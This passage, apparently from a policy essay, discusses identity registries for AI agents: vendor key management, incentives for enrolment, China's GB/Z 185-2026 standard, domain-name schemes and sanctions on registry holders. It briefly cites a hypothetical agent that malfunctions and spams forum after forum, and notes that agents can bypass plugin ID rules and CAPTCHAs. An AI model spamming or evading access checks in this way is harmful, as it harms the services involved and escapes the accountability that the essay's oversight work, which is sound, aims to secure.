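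The order might take weeks, but the vendor can stop the assistant on the first day because it doesn't have to name anyone. The rental firm can't block the assistant itself, and if the vendor ignores the complaint, the assistant can come back the next morning with a new suffix.

### Who has to be trusted

All of this depends on the vendor, which can decode any of its identifiers without a judge's approval. It also runs the assistants, so it can already see what they do. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal a deployer's records of which user is behind each ID, and that an overreaching government could demand them. A user who fears her own government might prefer a vendor abroad, but a fraudster who used one would also be harder to trace.

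The vendor can limit the damage from a stolen key by changing keys every month and using a few unencrypted bits in each suffix to show which key it used. A thief with one key could then decode only one month's identifiers. Once the period for complaints is over, the vendor can destroy the old key. After that, even the vendor can't read the identifiers in old shop logs, unless it has kept a separate list.

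The vendor could also split the key with an independent organisation, so that neither could decode a suffix without the other. This protects users from a thief or a dishonest employee. It offers less protection against a dishonest vendor, which could secretly record each identifier when issuing it.

Henry and Lee describe OpenRoaming, a similar arrangement for public Wi-Fi. A visitor to a hotel proves who they are to an identity provider, and the hotel can let them connect without learning their name. If the hotel requires their name, the visitor can refuse and go without its Wi-Fi.

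The registry doesn't need to learn anything about users. The central operator in Drake's design would need more trust, because it could record which banks and shops look up each agent.

A firm that runs its own agents under its own prefix is a harder case because it holds the key to its own identifiers. A court investigating the firm would have to ask it to decode them, and the firm could say it had lost the key. A registry could require such firms to deposit a copy of the key with an independent organisation, or to get their identifiers from a larger issuer that holds the key for them. The second option would also hide the sensor firm's price enquiries among those of the issuer's other customers.

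## Choosing who runs the registry and getting agents enrolled

A registry can make its block holders keep records and answer complaints, but first it needs companies to apply for blocks. Makers of network equipment apply out of self-interest. If the sensor firm invented its own addresses and two of its boards ended up with the same one in a customer's office, the customer would blame the boards and send them back. An address from a small IEEE block costs 22 cents, which is less than the firm would spend answering one complaint.

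An AI agent works just as well without an identifier, because websites send their replies to its IP address. Identifiers mostly benefit parties other than the vendor, such as a bank tracing a payment, while the vendor pays for the records and becomes easier to sue. Demand therefore has to come from the services that agents use, from insurers or from the law.

### How services and governments could create demand

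Enrolling its agents can help a careful deployer learn when one malfunctions. Chan and colleagues (2024) imagine an agent that recommends films and products, then malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums. A forum can cancel the agent's access, but the agent moves on to the next one. If the agent presents an ID, several forums can report the same number to the deployer, which can shut the agent down and tell its user. These reports don't help if the deployer ignores them.

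Services can pressure the others to enroll, for example by requiring an ID in plugins, the connectors agents use to search the web, send email or trade stocks. Plugins were attractive in 2024 because agents were bad at clicking through ordinary web pages. Agents have since become much better at this, so they can often avoid a plugin's rules by using the same web pages people use. Anyone can also write a plugin that doesn't require an ID.

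Chan and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the service itself, for example with rate limits. Suppose a hotel site allows 1,000 searches a minute to each agent with an identifier and ten a minute to each visitor without one. An agent that wants to compare 5,000 rooms needs five minutes with an identifier and more than eight hours without one, while a person looking for one room notices no difference. The weakness is in how the site counts visitors without identifiers. If it counts by IP address, someone who rents 1,000 addresses gets 10,000 searches a minute. If it sets a single shared limit, that person can use it up and shut out everyone else without an identifier.

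Sites could also use CAPTCHAs, the tests meant to keep software out. A visitor that failed would have to show an ID or accept limited service, and an agent with an ID could skip the test. Chan and colleagues considered this a stopgap even in 2024, because software was getting better at passing the tests.

Governments could require banks and other important services to ask agents for IDs, much as they already require identity checks on some payments by people. Chan and colleagues would apply the requirement to large transactions and to services that let agents contact people, such as telephone lines, messaging apps and sites that hire people for small online jobs.

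A government can also create demand as a customer. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said in August that agents need a common identity system before anyone can decide what they may do. The government had no such system across its agencies, and Cossa's office planned to start testing identity tools in the autumn. These plans concern agents on government systems, but a vendor that adds identifiers for one large customer can offer them to its other customers at little extra cost.

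Insurers could have a similar effect. An insurer that covers a bank against fraud might charge less if the bank accepted large payments only from numbered agents, since the insurer would then have a vendor to pursue for its losses.

The spread of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, is a precedent for adoption without a law, since no central authority forced websites to use it. Chan and colleagues credit awareness of its benefits and pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations. Browsers warned visitors about unencrypted sites, so the owners of those sites risked losing customers. A few browser makers could apply this pressure because almost everyone used their software. For agents, card networks and payment firms may be able to do the same because most shops depend on them.

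### Agents without a deployer

All of these incentives work through deployers, but some agents don't have one. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and run an agent on a home computer. If services start to require identifiers, the owner of such an agent will be locked out or have to switch to a commercial product.

For these users, Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free certificates for HTTPS. A program on the web server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt responds with a challenge, such as placing a certain file on the site. After completing the challenge, the program receives the certificate and later renews it automatically. Chan and colleagues suggest that a similar service could work with the software people use to run their own agents, but leave the details to others.

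In a registry of blocks, the free issuer could be an ordinary block holder. Suppose Tomas runs an agent at home to book tennis courts. When he installs the software, it creates a key pair and requests a durable agent number from the issuer. The issuer signs a credential for that number and key, and the software then numbers its own runs. One block in the 128-bit layout has room for 268 million such agents.

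It is hard to decide what the issuer should check. Let's Encrypt can test whether an applicant controls a website, because the website has a domain name that someone has paid for. Tomas's agent has nothing comparable. If the issuer checks nothing, a program can collect a million numbers overnight, and an agent blocked by a court can return under another number. The issuer could ask for a phone number, a small deposit or one of the security tokens in Drake's design. Each would make bulk enrolment more expensive but would also put off some honest users.

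Even an unchecked number has some use, because the tennis club can recognise the agent by its key and allow it more bookings once it has a good record. An agent with a new number should get no better treatment than one with no number, or people will discard numbers with bad records and get new ones. But the free issuer doesn't know who Tomas is, so it can't trace a complaint about his agent to him. Free issuance keeps honest users from being locked out but does little for attribution. Free website certificates have the same limit, since a fraudulent shop can get one for its own site.

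### What criminals do to the value of an identifier

Criminals can leave the identifier off, enroll with false details or use somebody else's agent. Chan and colleagues expect owners to hesitate before lending an ID, since the borrower can ruin its reputation. They are less hopeful about preventing agents from acting as proxies. An agent with an ID can buy something and pass it to a user whom the shop would have refused, just as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor.

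A registry can still make fraud harder to hide, but only after most honest agents have joined. Suppose one in 100 agents that visit a shop is fraudulent, and fraudulent agents never enroll. The shop must decide how suspicious to be of an agent without a number.

| Share of honest agents with identifiers | Share of unnumbered agents that are fraudulent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
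| 99% | 50% |

At 10% enrolment, the shop learns almost nothing from a missing number, so it has no reason to ask for numbers and vendors have no reason to provide them. At 99%, the shop could sensibly check every unnumbered agent by hand. The figures overstate the registry's usefulness, because some fraudsters will enroll. If half of them enrolled, the share in the third row would fall to 4.8%.

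This is a reason to start in one field, such as large payments, where a regulator could get nearly all honest agents enrolled at about the same time. A voluntary scheme for every kind of agent might stay in the top row for years.

### China's standard for agent identity codes

China has gone furthest towards a national scheme. GB/Z 185-2026, a series of documents called *Artificial Intelligence — Agent Interconnection*, sets out how agents from different companies should identify and work with one another. PlusStd's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the part on identity codes, dates it to 22 May 2026. The China Electronics Standardization Institute organised the drafting under the guidance of the industry ministry. More than 70 companies took part, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), which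 lists seven parts:

1. The overall architecture.
2. The format, assignment and management of identity codes.
3. Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication.
4. Descriptions of what an agent can do.
5. How agents find each other.
6. Interaction between two agents, within groups, or both.
7. The use of outside tools.

Newspapers disagree on the number of parts. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) also gives seven, while *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026) gives eight.

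The "Z" marks the series as technical guidance, so companies don't have to follow it, though they may still feel pressure to. 马 reports that three government bodies, including the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, called in May for stronger efforts to implement key standards for connecting agents. Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom were among the first to pilot the protocols.

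Under the standard, a company that wants a code for its agent applies to an identity registration service provider. If the agent passes verification, the provider opens an account, assigns the code and issues credentials. The registration can later be updated, suspended, reactivated or revoked. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact, so an agent that has lost its credentials should be unable to start new work with others that follow the standard.

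The codes are hierarchical, but the provider assigns each one, whereas a company holding an IEEE block numbers its own devices. The provider can therefore examine each agent and suspend it individually, but its workload grows with the number of agents. If checking an agent took ten minutes, checking a million would take 83 people a year.

The first codes were issued at a ceremony in Beijing. 卢 (2026), in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, reported on 23 July that agents in major industries had received more than 2,000 codes. If a single company numbered runs as fast as Lovable's users start projects, it would use 2,000 numbers in about 14 minutes.

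### The fields in the code

Neither the ministry nor PlusStd gives the layout of the code. The best clue comes from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents*, define an "agent identity code" and divide the system into five domains, four of which have the same names as the domains in the national standard. Their code may contain the following fields, shown here beside the nearest equivalents in the 128-bit layout:

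| Field in the university's draft | Nearest equivalent in a registry of blocks |
|---|---|
| Registration service center | The registry |
| Agent provider | Prefix |
| Serial number of the agent entity | Durable agent's number |
| Serial number of the instance | Run's number |
| Check code | None |

A check code, such as the last digit of a credit card number, is usually meant to catch copying mistakes. The 128-bit layout has no room for one, but programs rather than people would normally copy the identifiers.

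The close match with the durable agent and the run suggests that the two problems lead designers to a similar structure. But in Internet drafts, "may" means that a system can leave the item out. The draft also has no official standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force and was due to expire on 2 August 2026. Another draft, IETF's *MACP* (2026), also uses the term "agent identity code" and has a trusted management center issue the credentials.

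There is no sign that anyone in China numbers individual runs under the standard. The ministry describes one code for each agent, which is verified before the code is issued, and nobody could verify a run that lasts four seconds. A provider could let the agent's vendor fill in the instance field, which would be delegated assignment in the IEEE's sense, but only for that last field. The 2,000 codes probably identify products or long-lived agents. They would help the importer's bank find the vendor of the payments assistant, but the bank would still need the vendor's records to find Tuesday's session.

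### The CAICT network and two other platforms

A second Chinese scheme began inviting companies, universities and individual developers to apply in early October 2026, according to 李's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs a network that registers agents, verifies their identities, looks up their addresses and helps them find each other. CAICT began trials in Beijing and added a center in Xiamen on 18 September. Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reports that six applications joined there, and that the first to use the network for real business was an agent that traces the origin of goods from the BRICS countries.

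It is unclear how this network relates to GB/Z 185. Neither article mentions the standard, and a different institute led the work on it. A vendor with a code from the July ceremony may therefore have to register again to use CAICT's network.

The Xiamen center relies on Xinghuo, a state-backed blockchain with its own identifiers for industrial equipment and other things. 星火·链网, its documentation, describes an identifier that begins with did:bid:, followed by an optional four-character code for a subsidiary chain and a suffix of 22 to 42 characters. The chain code serves as a prefix: the main chain stores the location of each subsidiary chain, which then looks up its own identifiers. CAICT may use this format for agents, though neither article confirms it.

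Alibaba Cloud and the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which manages .cn domain names, released a third platform. According to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026), it ties an agent's identity to a domain name, adds certificates from two authorities and records each registration in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A fourth platform for registering and looking up agents appeared on 4 November at a conference in Wuzhen. Science and Technology Daily's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026) doesn't name the platform's operator, so the platform could be a new registry or part of one of the others. One of its stated purposes is to look up identities across domains, which is needed only because there are several registries.

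Xerox and the IEEE had no competitors in registering hardware addresses. Anyone designing a registry for agents now has to assume that other registries already exist, even within a single country that has a national standard.

### Building on domain names

CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud avoided creating a new hierarchy because the Internet already has one. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the top of the domain name system. The operator of .com can register example.com to a company, and the company can then create payments.example.com without asking anyone. A domain name therefore serves as a prefix, since it refers to one holder, who names everything below it.

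The Agent Name Service (ANS) has moved towards this approach. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, first proposed names such as

a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa

which contain a protocol, an agent, its skill, its provider, a version and an optional extra label. A registration authority would check each applicant and have a certificate issued, and the agent would have to renew it periodically. But "AcmeCorp" is not a domain name, so a new body similar to ICANN would have had to decide who could use it.

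The current design needs no such body for names. *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, from Agent Name Service (ANS), gives the example ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com, which the company has the right to use because it controls example.com. ANS is now a Linux Foundation project with a technical steering committee. Developers can already run a trial version, although the specifications are still drafts. The example name includes a version number but no instance number, so 1,000 copies of the payments agent would share it.

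In July, Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the Internet's basic protocols, became an adviser to Innovation Labs, which has submitted a similar design called DNSid to the Internet Engineering Task Force (Constantin, 2026, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*). DNSid would give each agent a lasting identity tied to an existing domain name. Innovation Labs belongs to Identity Digital, a company that runs domain-name registries and would presumably gain if every business needed a domain name for its agents.

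| Question | Block of numbers | Domain name |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to create the hierarchy? | A new registry | Nobody, since it exists |
| What does the identifier reveal at a glance? | Nothing without a lookup | The company, and often the agent's job |
| Can someone imitate a well-known company? | Hardly, since nobody recognises prefixes | Yes, with a name that looks similar |
| What happens when the holder leaves? | The registry retires the prefix | Another buyer can register the name |
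| Does it number runs? | Yes, in the suffix | Only if the holder adds a number |

The problem in the last row is easy to fix. A vendor could put the durable agent's number and the run's number in front of its domain name, as in 2a.0002f19.payments.example.com, and sign a credential for the whole name. It wouldn't have to publish an entry in the domain name system for each run.

Expired domain names are harder to handle, because a stranger who buys the payments vendor's old name can create agents under it. A permanent log of registrations helps by recording when somebody registers the name again with different keys, but the bank has to check the dates. A registry could also store a permanent number for each holder alongside its domain name.

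Domain names are probably the quicker way to start. Many deployers already have a domain, and Let's Encrypt shows that a program can check who controls one. A separate registry of blocks would have to offer something that domain names don't, such as verified legal identities, permanent prefixes and penalties for holders that ignore complaints.

### One root or several

The IEEE's scheme and Drake's both depend on a single operator, but a registry of blocks for agents can have several operators if they divide the numbers in advance.

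In the 128-bit layout, the first two hexadecimal digits of the prefix could identify the operator. That allows 256 registries with 16,777,216 blocks each. The payments vendor's prefix, 0000a7c3, would belong to registry 00. Someone still has to keep a list of which registry has which digits, but it would have at most 256 lines and rarely change. IP addresses work this way. IANA gives large ranges to five regional registries, which assign smaller ones to network operators.

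The designers of the Chinese protocols may have shifted in this direction. In *ACPs*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) put one root server above a tree of registration servers and wanted trusted organisations, such as telephone companies, to issue identifiers. The university's 2026 draft instead describes several autonomous domains, each with its own registration and authentication services.

Having several registries limits the harm any one of them can do. If each registry's certificates cover only its own range, a corrupt registry can't certify agents under another registry's prefixes. But a fraudster expelled from one registry can apply to another, so registries should share the legal entity identifiers of companies they have expelled. Banks could also demand extra checks on every agent from a lax registry, which would give that registry's honest customers a reason to complain or leave.

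Choosing an operator involves a similar trade-off. A government agency can enforce its rules, but foreign companies may doubt its motives. CAICT's Li Bingqi told Xiamen Daily that building the network early would strengthen China's ability to make rules and lead in governance. A company that sells cloud services or domain names can build a registry quickly, but it will have to judge complaints against its own customers. The IEEE is more neutral, but its Registration Authority has mostly assigned numbers, not investigated how people use them. A nonprofit whose board includes banks, deployers and consumer groups looks like the best fit, with a separate organization keeping the list of registries so that no registry can remove a rival.

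### Fees and checks on applicants

The IEEE's one-time fee suits hardware because a block needs little attention after the sale. A registry for agents should charge every year because keeping holders' contact details current and dealing with complaints is ongoing work. With about 54,000 holders, as many as the IEEE has registrations, a $100 annual fee would bring in $5.4 million a year.

An operator funded by fees has an incentive to accept every applicant. It can reduce this incentive by charging for applications whether or not they succeed, and by having outsiders audit a sample of its decisions each year.

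Alibaba Cloud's *Register your first agent* gives an example of a basic check. The applicant must verify the identity of at least one registrant, control a domain name and have a server certificate. An honest company can meet these requirements at very little expense. For holders whose agents make payments, a registry could also require proof of the company's legal identity (such as a verifiable legal entity identifier), an agreement to deposit copies of its records, and a contact for complaints that works at night. The registry can check that the contact works by sending a test complaint at 3 a.m. and timing the answer.

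The registry would check a company once and then trust it to number its own agents. This would take far less work than China's method, but it would also make it easier for a bad agent to get a number, so the registry would have to compensate with sanctions.

### Sanctions for a bad block holder

Withdrawing a block also harms the vendor's honest customers. Suppose 60 of the payments vendor's 40,000 customers are fraudsters, and the vendor ignores complaints about them. If the registry withdraws the vendor's certificate, banks will reject the other 39,940 customers' assistants as well. A registry with no other penalty will hesitate to use this one, and vendors will know it is reluctant.

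Milder steps could come first:

1. The registry sets a deadline for an answer, perhaps 24 hours for payments.
2. If the vendor misses it, the registry takes part of a deposit that the vendor paid when it joined.
3. The registry publishes the numbers of the 60 agents, so that banks can reject them without the vendor's help.
4. It lowers the vendor's tier, which tells banks to confirm large payments by phone.
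5. It replaces the vendor's certificate with one that covers only the durable agents that already exist. Current customers can carry on, but the vendor can't enroll new ones. This works if the vendor has assigned those numbers in order.
6. It announces a date for withdrawing the block, which gives customers time to move.

A vendor that is a criminal enterprise should face the last step immediately, without the notice. Banks would learn of the withdrawal the next time they downloaded the list of withdrawn certificates, so a bank that downloads it hourly could accept bad payments for up to an hour.

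Some people will want to misuse the registry's power to expel companies. A competitor might send false complaints, or a government might want to silence an activist group's agents. The registry should publish its reasons for expelling a company and let the company appeal to a panel that the registry doesn't appoint. In an emergency, the registry could suspend a company immediately, as long as the panel reviewed the case within a few days.

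### Recognition across borders

Suppose a Chinese supplier's sales agent offers the importer's assistant a discount for early payment. The sales agent has a GB/Z 185 code, and the assistant has a number from a registry of blocks. Each can check the other's credential only if it has the public key of the other's registry and a reason to trust it.

China is promoting its standard abroad. 卢 reports that an English translation is available, that Russian and Arabic ones will follow, and that there are plans to work with Southeast Asian countries. Participants at the Wuzhen conference called for open, non-discriminatory international standards for connecting agents. A shared format would let the importer's software read the supplier's code, but it wouldn't show how carefully the Chinese provider had checked the supplier.

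The university's 2026 draft includes a component that keeps a list of trusted foreign domains and limits dealings with the rest. The importer's vendor could use such a list to recognise a registry for some purposes only. The vendor might let the assistant discuss prices with any agent from a listed registry, but allow a payment only if a company in the importer's country had agreed to take responsibility for the supplier's agent.

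A registry has to obey the sanctions laws of the country where it is based, so it may have to refuse or expel foreign companies that have done nothing wrong as block holders. If there were several registries, those companies could get numbers from one in another country, although banks in the sanctioning country might still have to reject those numbers.

If the discount turns out to be a fraud, the importer will need the supplier's records as well as a valid code. Registries should therefore agree that the one-day rule for preserving records also covers complaints from other registries, even when only a court can order the records' release.
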